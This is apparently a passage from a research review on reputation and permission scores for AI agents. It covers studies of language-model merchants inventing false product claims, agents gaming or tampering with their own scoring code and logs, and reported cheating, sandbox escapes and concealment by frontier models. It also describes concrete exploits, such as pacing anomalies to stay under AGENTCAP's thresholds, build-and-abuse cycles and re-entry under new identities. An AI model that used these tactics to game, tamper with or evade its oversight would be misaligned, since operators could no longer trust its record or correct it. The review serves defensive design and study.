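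Lei and colleagues also tried to put the sellers under financial pressure by posting messages about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. In the markets with ratings only, the average number of counterfeits was between 7.4 and 9.8, compared with 45.8 in the runs without pressure, although the researchers had expected the pressure to encourage fraud.

The experiment doesn't show that pressure makes agents honest, because the pressure runs also let sellers message each other. According to the main text, the earlier runs did not. Sellers who discuss their plans in front of one another might settle on honest goods, or the extra step might make them plan more carefully. The messages about fees and prices also didn't change actual costs or prices. Separating the effect of messaging from that of pressure would require runs with messaging but no pressure, and the experiment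 had none. One passage in the appendix contradicts the main text by saying that the earlier runs had messaging too. If that passage is right, the difference between the runs has no obvious explanation.

Warrants reduced counterfeits to 0.0 under fee pressure and 1.0 under loan pressure. They made little difference in the price war, where there were 8.0 counterfeits with warrants and 9.8 without.

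### A penalty that relies on complaints

The simulated marketplace of Yang and colleagues shows more clearly whether agents respond to a falling score, because a bad reputation there reduces sales. Language-model merchants write product listings from an incomplete set of true facts and can add claims of their own. The researchers know every product's true attributes, but the platform has only buyers' complaints as evidence. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

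Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the claims the merchants added were false, despite an instruction to list only genuine attributes. However, the competitive prompts conflicted strongly with that instruction. One made beating competitors the merchant's only objective, and another included the order to "ignore generic disclaimers". The experiment therefore shows which instruction these models followed when two conflicted, and is weaker evidence about how they behave when the only instruction is to be honest.

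When language-model buyers had to choose between an honest listing and one with invented features, they picked the one with invented features at least 80% of the time.

The platform's penalty is an amount it subtracts from a merchant's reputation *r*, which runs from 0 to 1. If *D* is the share of buyers who complain,

penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *c* sets the strength of the penalty. The tolerance *τ* is the complaint rate allowed without penalty, since even an honest merchant would get some complaints, and *λ* increases the penalty for merchants with a good reputation. In this market *τ* was about 0.075 and *λ* about 3.6. A merchant with a 6% complaint rate loses nothing. At 17.5%, a merchant with no reputation loses 0.10*c* and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c*.

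The tolerance protects honest merchants as intended. Under this rule, they kept all their sales with the tolerance but only 89% without it. The rising severity is meant to offset the fall in complaints against trusted sellers. A value of 3.6 corresponds to misled buyers complaining 4.6 times as often about a merchant with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. Yang and colleagues assumed this ratio rather than measuring it.

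The tolerance also weakens the offset. If the same amount of lying draws complaints from 46% of buyers when the merchant has no reputation and from 10% when its reputation is perfect, the penalties are 0.385*c* and 0.115*c*. The rising severity increases the trusted merchant's penalty from 0.025*c* to 0.115*c*, but that is still less than a third of the penalty for a merchant with no reputation.

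### When merchants changed their behavior

To find out whether merchants respond to penalties, Yang and colleagues compared several groups over six rounds. In one group, the merchants' reputation stayed high whatever they claimed, while in another, lying was penalized. Merchants in both groups could see their star rating every round and knew that sales depended on it. They also received, at matching points, a bland note about reviewing how they had approached the listing.

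With the penalty alone, merchants that lost reputation and sales for lying lied about as much as those that lost nothing. This is probably the study's most important result for the argument about learned gaming. The models did not work out from their falling scores that lying was the cause, at least not within six rounds.

A third group faced the same penalty but received a different note after its reputation fell. The note attributed the fall to whatever the merchant had last changed and included an instruction to reverse that change. In a version with memory, this lesson was repeated for the rest of the run. Compared with merchants that could lie without penalty, merchants with memory made fewer false claims. The drop was 57 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B and 62 in Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that had lied most, and 17 in GPT-4.1-mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without memory, merchants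 went back to lying once their reputation recovered. This probably reflects the timing of the note rather than a plan to rebuild a reputation and then abuse it, although the pattern looks like one.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding a note to the merchant's prompt in every round that claims it couldn't support would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Without the note, the merchant linked a fall in reputation to its own claims in 27–69% of cases in its written reasoning, but around half of its added claims were still false. With the note, it made this link in 62–80% of cases, and the share of added claims that were false fell to 6–31%.

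Their explanation is that telling a merchant about an incentive changes what it says, but it acts differently only after experiencing the penalty. But the merchants who had read the rule also incurred the penalty, so experience can't fully explain the difference. The wording and timing of the two texts seem more important. The rule was a general fact that the merchant had to weigh against an equally general warning about losing buyers to rivals with longer lists of features. The note arrived just after a loss, identified a cause and gave a direct order, which a merchant could obey without reasoning about reputation.

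Yang and colleagues describe the change as self-interest, not compliance, because the note mentions neither honesty nor lying. The bland note they also tested shows that not just any extra text would have worked. But it contained no order to reverse anything, so it doesn't rule out obedience. A better test would report the fall in reputation without giving advice, or give the same order to merchants whose reputation hadn't fallen.

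Whichever explanation is right, the result should worry anyone who relies on scores. The merchants had a note reminding them to protect their reputation, and the obvious way to do that in this market was to remove false claims. If discouraging complaints had been easier, they might have responded to the same note by doing that instead. An operator who adds a similar reminder to an agent's memory supplies much of what the second and fourth premises require.

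These models struggled to game the system deliberately. The researchers told some merchants about the tolerance, without giving its exact value, and instructed them to make as many attractive claims as they could while keeping complaints just below it. The merchants overshot badly. Between 47% and 77% of their claims were false, and they lost their reputation. A merchant that calibrated its lying perfectly would have stayed below the tolerance indefinitely, but it would have misled only about 2% of buyers. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure is weak evidence about what current models could do.

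### When learning leads to deference

Agents can also learn to accept oversight. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can step in only if the agent asks. Its main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting alone can't leave the human worse off.

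One condition is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, where whenever one player alone changes its behavior, the change in its reward equals the change in a single function that both players share. The other is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked that would disappear if the agent acted alone. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing.

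The experiment used 144 tool-use scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions don't make clear which guests. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model were trained, one as the agent and one as the human overseer, and no real people took part. On scenarios held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, while the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

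This result supports the view that training can produce well-judged deference. But the training setup identified which steps were risky and penalized violations whether or not an overseer would have noticed them. A real track record depends on the share of violations that overseers detect, which often falls after an agent is promoted. The agent also had nothing to gain from looking trustworthy, because its permissions never changed.

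The prospect of promotion would give an agent a private reason not to ask. In a smaller test by Overman and Bayati, the penalty was 50 points for a violation and 0.1 for asking. If asking always prevents the violation, the agent should ask whenever the risk is above 0.1/50, or 0.2%. If not asking also improved its chance of promotion by an amount worth 5 points, it would ask only when the risk was above 5.1/50, or 10.2%. A score that counts refused requests against the agent, like the one in the AWS design, gives it this kind of private benefit from not asking.

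Overman and Bayati do allow for some difference between the players' rewards. If each player's reward differs from the shared one by at most *κ* per step, an agent that gains by acting alone can reduce the human's total by no more than

4*κ* / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With *γ* = 0.99, a difference of only 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40 points, which is most of the cost of a violation. This is a worst case, and in a small test with unequal costs the players still learned to avoid every violation. But the guarantee becomes weak quickly when the agent cares about the distant future, and a stake in later promotions is a reason to care about it.

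Other training can have the opposite effect. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning could widen the gap between monitored and unmonitored behavior in a model they had first given certain goals. A control model mostly showed no such effect.

### Agents that earn their tools

None of these experiments let an agent earn access to tools. Several recent designs make tool permissions depend on a running score, but their tests don't involve agents that learn. *AGENTCAP* (2026) starts each agent with a trust score of 0.8. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the current score and 1, and an anomaly cuts the score by 30%. After two anomalies in a row the agent loses permission to write, and after three the system isolates it. *AGENTCAP* tested 23 configurations of these settings and counted how many anomalies it took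 to isolate the agent.

An agent that learned the settings could do better than that. One anomaly takes its score from 0.8 to 0.56, which is still high enough for it to be allowed to write, and 79 normal outcomes bring it back to 0.8. It could therefore misbehave once in every 80 actions and never lose a permission. The tests didn't address whether any agent would discover this by itself.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) considers an agent that cooperates until it gains high-risk permissions and then abuses them, but the paper assumes the attacker behaves this way rather than showing that an agent learned to. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) lets agents earn authority only below a fixed ceiling, because evidence that an agent produces about itself shouldn't serve as a security boundary. The ceiling limits the damage if an agent learns to manage its score.

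No published experiment appears to have let agents earn tool permissions over many rounds while they learned from the results. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from markets where reputation affects sales, or is meant to, and from small learning systems in artificial games.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could train two groups of agents on the same sequence of tasks and show both groups their scores, but assign tools by score in the first group and at random in the second. The prompts would not mention ways to exploit the score, and the researchers would audit the same share of each group's work, chosen at random. If scores rose more in the first group but its audited work was no better than the second group's, the agents would have learned to game the score. Training would have to continue well past the first promotion to detect build-and-abuse cycles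 as well.

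## Tampering with the record

An agent that can alter its track record, or the software that computes its score, can gain permissions without changing its work. It may also destroy the evidence that would have exposed it, whereas an agent that only games its score still leaves a true record of what it did.

### Where an agent can interfere

The usual definition of tampering comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the reward as the output of a process. A program computes the reward from sensor data or logs, and people may update the program as they see how the agent behaves. The paper defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on that process, a definition that excludes gaming.

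A permission system has the same parts, so a refund agent could tamper in four ways.

| What the agent alters | Type of tampering | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring code | Reward function | It sets the weight on failed refunds to zero |
| Feedback from people | Reward function | It misleads reviewers whose ratings the operator uses to adjust the scoring |
| The log | Input | It deletes the entry for a failed refund |
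| Other information behind the score | Input | It fabricates a customer's confirmation |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the incentive with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes its reward sets both to +1 and delivers rocks and diamonds alike. Avoiding the user would also count as tampering, because the designers were relying on that correction.

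One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward program in force when it makes the decision. Write *S*ₜ for the state of the world at time *t*, Θₜ for the program's settings at that time, and *k* for the moment of decision. The agent then maximizes

the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ) instead of the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

The agent now gains nothing by switching the settings to inflate later rewards. But an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later choices still has a reason to prevent one, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though its program will never change neither seeks nor resists changes to it.

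The proof assumes that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A permission score doesn't meet this condition, because a higher score unlocks tools. If developers reward the agent for something else, such as completed refunds, the score is part of the agent's surroundings and the remedy doesn't cover it. Because more tools let the agent complete more refunds, it could be indifferent to its reward program and still have an incentive to edit its permissions.

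### Models that could alter their own reward

In the best-known early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a sequence of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 studies, reports that the models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to do so. They did this less than 1% of the time in settings held back from training. Retraining the models on behavior without gaming didn't eliminate the rewriting, and neither did training them to be harmless.

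Uuk and colleagues rate this evidence as having significant limitations, mainly because such a sequence of training tasks may not arise naturally. Even a rate this low can matter when an agent has many chances to tamper. If it tampers in 0.5% of the cases where it can, it has a 92% probability of doing so at least once in 500 cases. Tampering once can also do more lasting harm than issuing one bad refund, because a successful change to the scoring code can hide every bad refund that follows.

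According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. If the same is true of agents trained on permission scores, operators who tolerate harmless-looking gaming could make tampering more likely.

Tampering can also begin with an accidental discovery. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across a scoring script or metadata file while exploring their workspace in the normal course of a task. The system prompt in these tests does not mention evaluation or oversight.

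### Agents that rewrite their own scoring code

The closest evidence on record tampering comes from self-improving agents. These agents repeatedly edit the software around their language model, including the code that runs tasks, scores results, keeps logs and chooses which version to build on. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for edits that corrupt this process. In their opening example, an edit is mostly harmless, but two of its lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the software saves it.

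To find an auditor of known accuracy, the researchers had a language model insert tampering edits into real changes from three systems. Each tampering edit had a harmless counterpart in the same place with the same apparent purpose. GPT 5.6 Luna, which they chose for its low cost, located 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. GPT 5.6 Sol located 86.7% but cost about 30 times as much and wrongly flagged 9.3%. A small model they trained for the job located 83.4% but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, so an operator couldn't rely on it alone.

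Wang and colleagues then applied Luna to published runs of four self-improving systems and ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents can modify their workspace.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings still active in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
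| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In DGM, 30% of the 166 findings concerned the code that keeps records. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned the code that evaluates results. An operator who protected only the log would therefore have missed most of the suspicious edits in both systems.

The percentages probably overstate deliberate tampering. Wang and colleagues count an edit regardless of its purpose or its effect on the score, so a bug that drops failed results counts too. False alarms also accumulate across edits. If a change contains 20 harmless edits and Luna wrongly flags each with a probability of 6.3%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.937²⁰, or about 73%, almost exactly the rate for HyperAgents. Most ordinary edits are presumably easier to recognize as harmless than the test edits, which closely matched real tampering, and Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's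 output by hand. But without knowing how many edits each change contained, it is hard to say how much false alarms inflate the percentages in the table.

In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still active in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. An auditor who examines only the latest change would miss them. A false entry in a permission record could last just as long if every new score includes it.

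These agents were allowed to edit the software used to evaluate them. The obvious precaution is to deny agents that access, as the AWS and Sato designs largely do.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

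*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, along with reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. That is a serious failure, but the agent didn't alter any score. The paper's average combines all these kinds of cheating, so it doesn't give a rate for tampering alone. It also describes single runs, whereas a permission record builds up over months and determines which tools the agent gets.

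In Anthropic's November 2026 results, Claude Mythos 5.2 was run in a deliberately weakened test environment and used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Using someone else's credential could be a first step toward altering a log, but a model may also do it just to finish its task, so the figure doesn't measure how often models tamper with records.

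In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about larger ones. A permission rule relies on the weaker inference that honest work on small tasks predicts honest work on large ones. Build-and-abuse cycles exploit this assumption.

Instructions not to cheat only partly prevent cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A permission rule that counted passes would have overstated their honest success rate by more than half. Under the strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behavior and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, warnings made four models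 cheat more, and cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test infrastructure. Banning one shortcut in a permission system might likewise lead an agent to target the software that holds its record.

Reports from ordinary use show that concealment also happens outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports. Software labeled 45 of them as tampering with tests and 87 as faking a metric. Neither collection can show how often this happens, because both depend on someone noticing the misbehavior, and successful tampering is harder to notice.

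Researchers could estimate how often agents tamper with their records by planting opportunities to do so and counting how often agents take them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable exploits into coding tasks so that software can identify cheating without human inspectors or AI judges. An operator could similarly plant a decoy permission record that has no legitimate use in the agent's task. Any attempt to change the decoy would be fairly direct evidence of tampering, although an agent that recognized the test might leave it alone.

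### Signed logs kept outside the agent

The main defense is to keep the log where the agent can't write to it. In Sato's design, a separate component records each action and signs the entry with a private key the agent doesn't have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the entry since. Score updates also identify the preceding event, so a deletion from the middle leaves a visible gap. Someone could still delete the newest entries undetected, unless another party knows how long the log should be.

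The stored score is derived from the log, so if an agent managed to change its score from 0.60 to 0.90, software could recompute it and restore the correct figure. When an outside analyst computes the scores, the draft requires the component to check them against the log before accepting them.

The draft's latest version also requires the summary of an agent's record to reach the human reviewer inside a signed request. The summary contains a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. The hash alone wouldn't prove the summary is genuine, because someone who altered the summary could compute a new hash to match, but they couldn't produce a new signature without the key.

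The AWS design enforces its access rules outside the agent, but its early checks run inside the agent's process. One of these checks lowers the agent's score when it detects an attempted injection. An attacker who took control of that process could perhaps suppress the penalty before it reached the record. The access rules would still block a forbidden tool call, but they wouldn't restore the missing penalty. It would be safer to run every check that affects the score outside the agent.

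Separation can fail. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, so they prefer to remove the incentive to tamper.

Even a perfectly secure log can be misleading, because a refund to the wrong customer can enter it as a correctly signed success.

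### What agents write about themselves

Agents also supply some of the evidence that determines their scores. Both designs use the agent's stated confidence, and the AWS design also assesses the agent's reasoning before it acts. Even if a signed entry proves that an agent stated 90% confidence or gave a careful explanation, the confidence may not have been sincere, and the explanation may not describe how the agent reached its decision.

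AWS compares stated confidence with past accuracy, which catches some false claims but not all. Suppose an agent succeeds at all 90 easy tasks and half of 10 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If it states 95% confidence every time, its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but the operator gets no warning about the hard tasks, where it fails half the time. To catch this, the operator would have to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each kind of task.

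Explanations are harder to check. In the AWS score, reasoning quality is part of compliance, which counts for 20% of the total. Suppose an agent scores 96 on each of the other four dimensions. A compliance score of 100 would bring its total to 96.8, above the 96 needed for promotion to the top tier, while a 90 would leave it short at 94.8. Better-written explanations could therefore get an agent promoted even if its actions were the same.

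Everitt and colleagues describe a partial safeguard against false inputs. When an agent and its reward program share the same observations, corrupting them also deprives the agent of information it needs. For example, a robot that covers its own camera to raise its score can no longer see where it is going. The safeguard doesn't apply here, because a misleading written explanation may not hinder the agent at all when it issues the next refund.

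There is some evidence that agents' accounts of their own cheating are unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the models also failed to acknowledge it while completing tasks, and when a user challenged them, they described it as wrong less than half the time. This doesn't show that they lied to protect a score, because an agent may not recognize what it did as cheating. In either case, the cheating can be missing from the operator's record.

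Operators can still use explanations to investigate failures without rewarding agents for writing them. A score should rest mainly on evidence from other parties, such as whether the right customer received the money. An operator could also recompute each agent's score without anything the agent wrote and review any promotion the agent would not have earned with the recomputed score.

### When the operator distorts the record

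The people who run an agent may have more to gain from a good record than the agent does. Sato's draft acknowledges that an operator could inflate scores by making old evidence fade very slowly. It requires a log entry for each such change, which helps only if someone outside the company reads the log.

The robotaxi company Cruise shows how this can happen with an accurate recording. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Later that month, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the footage it first saw ended when the taxi stopped, before the dragging. Cruise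 said it had shown the full video.

By the DMV's account, every frame officials saw was genuine, so a signature on the footage wouldn't have solved the problem. They needed the complete recording, or at least a way to tell that some was missing. Numbered entries would help, since a regulator who receives entries 1 to 40 of a 60-entry log can ask for the rest.

Signatures also offer little protection against a company that holds the signing key, because it can rewrite the log and sign it again. The company could send a hash of the log to an outside body every day, so that a log rewritten later would no longer match its hash. The outside body wouldn't have to see any private data. But hashes can't reveal an event that the company never logged. To find out about those events, a regulator needs sources the company doesn't control, such as customers, police and hospitals. In the Cruise case, the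 DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

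## Model updates, copies and new identities

Even a complete and accurate log does not establish whose conduct it describes. An agent can keep its name while its developer replaces the underlying model, rewrites the prompt or starts a thousand copies. It can also return under a new name after misbehaving.

When an agent changes, an operator can carry over its track record, give its past actions less weight, or reset the record, and each choice risks a different mistake.

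| What changes | Risk of carrying over | Risk of discounting | Risk of resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A worse model keeps permissions it never earned | The discount is a guess about how much the model changed | Developers put off useful updates to keep their tier |
| The prompt or tools | Permissions extend to actions the agent has never taken | A trivial edit costs as much as a major one | A trivial edit wipes out a bad record |
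| One agent becomes a thousand copies | One promotion gives a single flaw a thousand chances to do harm | Copies may have less in common than the discount assumes | Identical copies land on different tiers by luck |
| A helper acts for another agent | The helper gets permissions it hasn't earned | A trusted agent loses permissions when it uses a new helper | The helper can do almost nothing |

### A new model under an old name

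Suppose an agent has 500 successes and no failures, and its developer switches to a model that fails 10% of the time. If the record carries over, the agent's Beta score stays above the 0.98 threshold that Li and colleagues suggest for about 113 more actions, 11 of them failures. If the operator counts the old successes at a tenth of their weight, the score starts at 51/52, or 0.981. The agent keeps its tier at first but will almost certainly lose it at the first failure. After a full reset, even a flawless new model needs 49 actions to qualify again.

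Discounting looks best here, but it still lets an untested model act with its predecessor's permissions until something goes wrong. An operator could close that gap by reviewing the new model's first actions before it takes them.

In the AWS design, a changed agent may have to pass the delivery gate again, but AWS gives no rule for what then happens to its score. If the score carries over and is a simple average of the last 50 actions, an agent at 95 whose new version performs at 60 drops from the top tier to Trusted after 6 actions. It reaches Supervised, the tier for a score of 60, after 35 actions in total.

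The opposite mistake can occur in the AWS design, which demotes an unsafe agent and restores its last stable version. The old version is then demoted for the new version's behavior. This is a sensible precaution if both versions might share the flaw, but otherwise it only delays useful work.

Sato attaches the record to the agent's identity and recommends tying that identity to a stable software credential. A new credential resets the record. The draft has no rule for replacing the model under an existing credential, so an operator could swap models and keep the record, or issue a new credential to an unchanged agent and lose the record.

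### New prompts and tools

A new tool is easier to handle than a new model, because it mostly affects the actions that use it. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose keeping a separate "reputation card" for each type of work and giving more weight to results confirmed by stricter checks. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, and another has completed 30 security audits with 85% success under expert review. For a new audit, their system ignores the debugging tasks and favors the second agent. With such cards, an operator who gives a refund agent a payment tool could start an empty card for payments and leave the refund card unchanged.

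In the AWS design, a new tool could lower the agent's single score, because part of it depends on the agent keeping a stable pattern of tool use.

A prompt edit is harder to contain, since one sentence can change how the agent handles every task. Resetting the whole record after each edit would be cautious, but it would also let a developer erase an agent's violations by editing its prompt. It therefore seems better to treat good and bad evidence differently. After an edit, the operator could discount past successes but keep past violations on the record until the developer shows, in tests that recreate the original situations, that the new version no longer commits them.

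### A thousand copies

If 1,000 copies of an agent each complete 50 actions without a failure, their pooled record has 50,000 actions and no failures. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.006%, compared with 6% for any one copy. But the actions aren't independent trials, because the copies share flaws, and an injected instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

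Separate records have their own problem, because luck will give some copies a clean record and promote them ahead of others that are identical.

Neither design settles this. Sato computes scores for each agent identity, so the outcome depends on whether the copies share an identity. If they do, together they could meet the minimum of 20 sessions within minutes, before anyone has had time to complain about the first session.

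An operator could pool the successes of an agent's copies to estimate ordinary error rates, but should count a serious violation against every copy until someone finds the cause. If one of 1,000 copies falls for a prompt injection, demoting only that copy would leave 999 others with the same weakness and wider permissions. Limits on losses should also apply to all the copies combined.

### Delegation between tiers

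Under the AWS rule, a delegated action gets the permissions of the lowest-tier agent in the chain. If a Probation agent delegates a file deletion to an Autonomous one, the system applies Probation permissions and blocks the deletion. Without this rule, any agent could get around its own tier by delegating to a more trusted agent. The rule also means that an Autonomous agent needs human approval for a risky write it hands to a Supervised helper.

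This becomes restrictive in long chains. If 90% of agents are on the Trusted tier or higher, a chain of five chosen at random has only a 59% chance of including no agent from a lower tier. Operators may respond by promoting helpers too readily.

The rule also covers only formal delegation. If a Supervised agent writes a misleading note that an Autonomous agent later reads and acts on, the Autonomous agent is the only one in the delegation chain, so its full permissions apply. Abadi and Fournet's older scheme was stricter here, because untrusted code lowered a program's rights even after that code had finished running.

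When one agent delegates an action to another, the system must decide whose record the action should enter, separately from what permissions apply. If a failure counts only against the helper, the first agent can protect its score by handing off difficult work. If it counts only against the first agent, the helper still looks reliable to its next client. Counting the failure against both avoids these problems, though it may penalize an agent that had no reason to doubt its helper. Sato also requires the system to revoke the permissions that other agents derived from an agent when it automatically reduces that agent's authority.

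### Why free names make newcomers pay

An agent benefits from re-entering under a new name whenever a newcomer's position is better than its current one. In Sato's design, an agent whose scores have fallen to 0.2 could return at 0.5, although it would need 20 new sessions before it could be promoted. An agent on the lowest AWS tier loses nothing by starting again, because new agents start on that tier too.

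Operators can therefore punish misconduct only as harshly as they treat newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the resulting losses in a game where players are paired at random each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0 each. If only one player cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a fraction *α* of the players leaves and newcomers take their place. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

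Players with permanent names can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, an offender can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick propose making newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans even though each veteran cheats them with probability *q*.

The dues must be high enough to deter veterans from cheating one another. Cheating gains a veteran 1 immediately. With probability 1 − *α*, the cheat is still there in the next round and has to play as a newcomer. When veterans are collecting dues, this costs the cheat 2 against a veteran (losing 1 instead of gaining 1) and 1 against another newcomer (gaining 1 instead of 2). Since about a fraction *α* of players are newcomers, the expected cost equals the gain when

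(1 − *α*) × *q* × [2(1 − *α*) + *α*] = 1

If 10% of players leave each round, *q* is about 0.58, so veterans must cheat newcomers in more than half of their meetings. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.95. Newcomers bear most of this loss, and those who leave early never gain from cheating newcomers in turn.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable convention does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Punishing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would rarely spare them, because in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

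An operator has a reason to start every new agent on the lowest tier even if it is confident that most new agents are reliable. More generous treatment would also benefit offenders who return under new identities, like those who prospered in Kerr and Cohen's simulations.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but the same fee hurts some people more than others. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players who feel a fee only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With *α* at 0.1, the fee must be about 111 to deter wealthy players, but a poor player expects to earn only about 10 from the game and would stay out. For AI agents, a fee that deters a large fraudulent company could exclude an honest developer working alone.

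### When a good reputation is worth stealing with

*Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, adds that reputation brings an agent more business, which increases both what it would lose by cheating and what it could steal.

In the model, *v* is the volume of business that the agent's reputation attracts, from 0 to 1. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit. An agent that cheats takes a share *θ* of the current volume, pays a reset cost *K* and starts again with a small volume *v*₀. The market can also require a stake equal to a share *b* of the volume, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Locking up the stake costs the agent *a* per unit. The agent values next period's income at *β* times current income.

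The formula is simplest when reputation changes very slowly and a restarted agent would stay honest. Honesty then pays at least as well as abuse when

(*f* − *ab*)*v* / (1 − *β*) ≥ (*θ* − *b*)*v* − *K* + *β*(*f* − *ab*)*v*₀ / (1 − *β*)

The left side is the value of staying honest forever. The right side is the amount stolen, minus the lost stake and reset cost, plus honest income after the restart. If cheating is also profitable for a newcomer, the agent will keep cheating and restarting, so the last term has to include the gains from repeated cheating instead of honest income.

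The paper's numerical examples use *f* = 0.06, *θ* = 0.7, *K* = 0.05, *v*₀ = 0.01, *β* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.03. Putting these into the formula gives the first and last rows below. In the middle row, the reset cost is zero.

| Setting | Value of honesty | Value of abuse | When abuse pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, reset cost 0.05 | 0.60*v* | 0.70*v* − 0.045 | *v* above 0.446 |
| No stake, free reset | 0.60*v* | 0.70*v* + 0.063 | Always |
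| 10% stake, reset cost 0.05 | 0.57*v* | 0.60*v* − 0.045 | Never |

In the first row, reputation deters a small agent from abuse but stops doing so once the agent has built up almost half of the maximum business. Raising the reset cost to about 0.105, less than two periods' fees at full volume, would deter abuse at every volume. A stake of about 8% would do the same.

The result is sensitive to how much the agent values the future. If *β* is 0.95 instead of 0.9, honest income is worth 1.2*v*, and abuse is never profitable, even without a stake.

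A 10% stake also costs honest agents 0.003 per unit of business, or 5% of their fee. In the model, a larger stake never increases the effort honest agents put into quality and can reduce it, because it makes future business less profitable. *Tempting the Agent* therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents abuse.

The calculation assumes that a cheat always forfeits its stake. Suppose instead that the market seizes the stake only 20% of the time, although the cheat still has to restart. With a 10% stake, abuse is then profitable above a volume of 0.408, lower than the 0.446 without any stake. The honest agent bears the full cost of the deposit, while the cheat usually gets it back. This variation isn't in the paper, and none of the numbers come from real markets, but it suggests that a stake is a poor substitute for detection.

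### A live market with cheap identities

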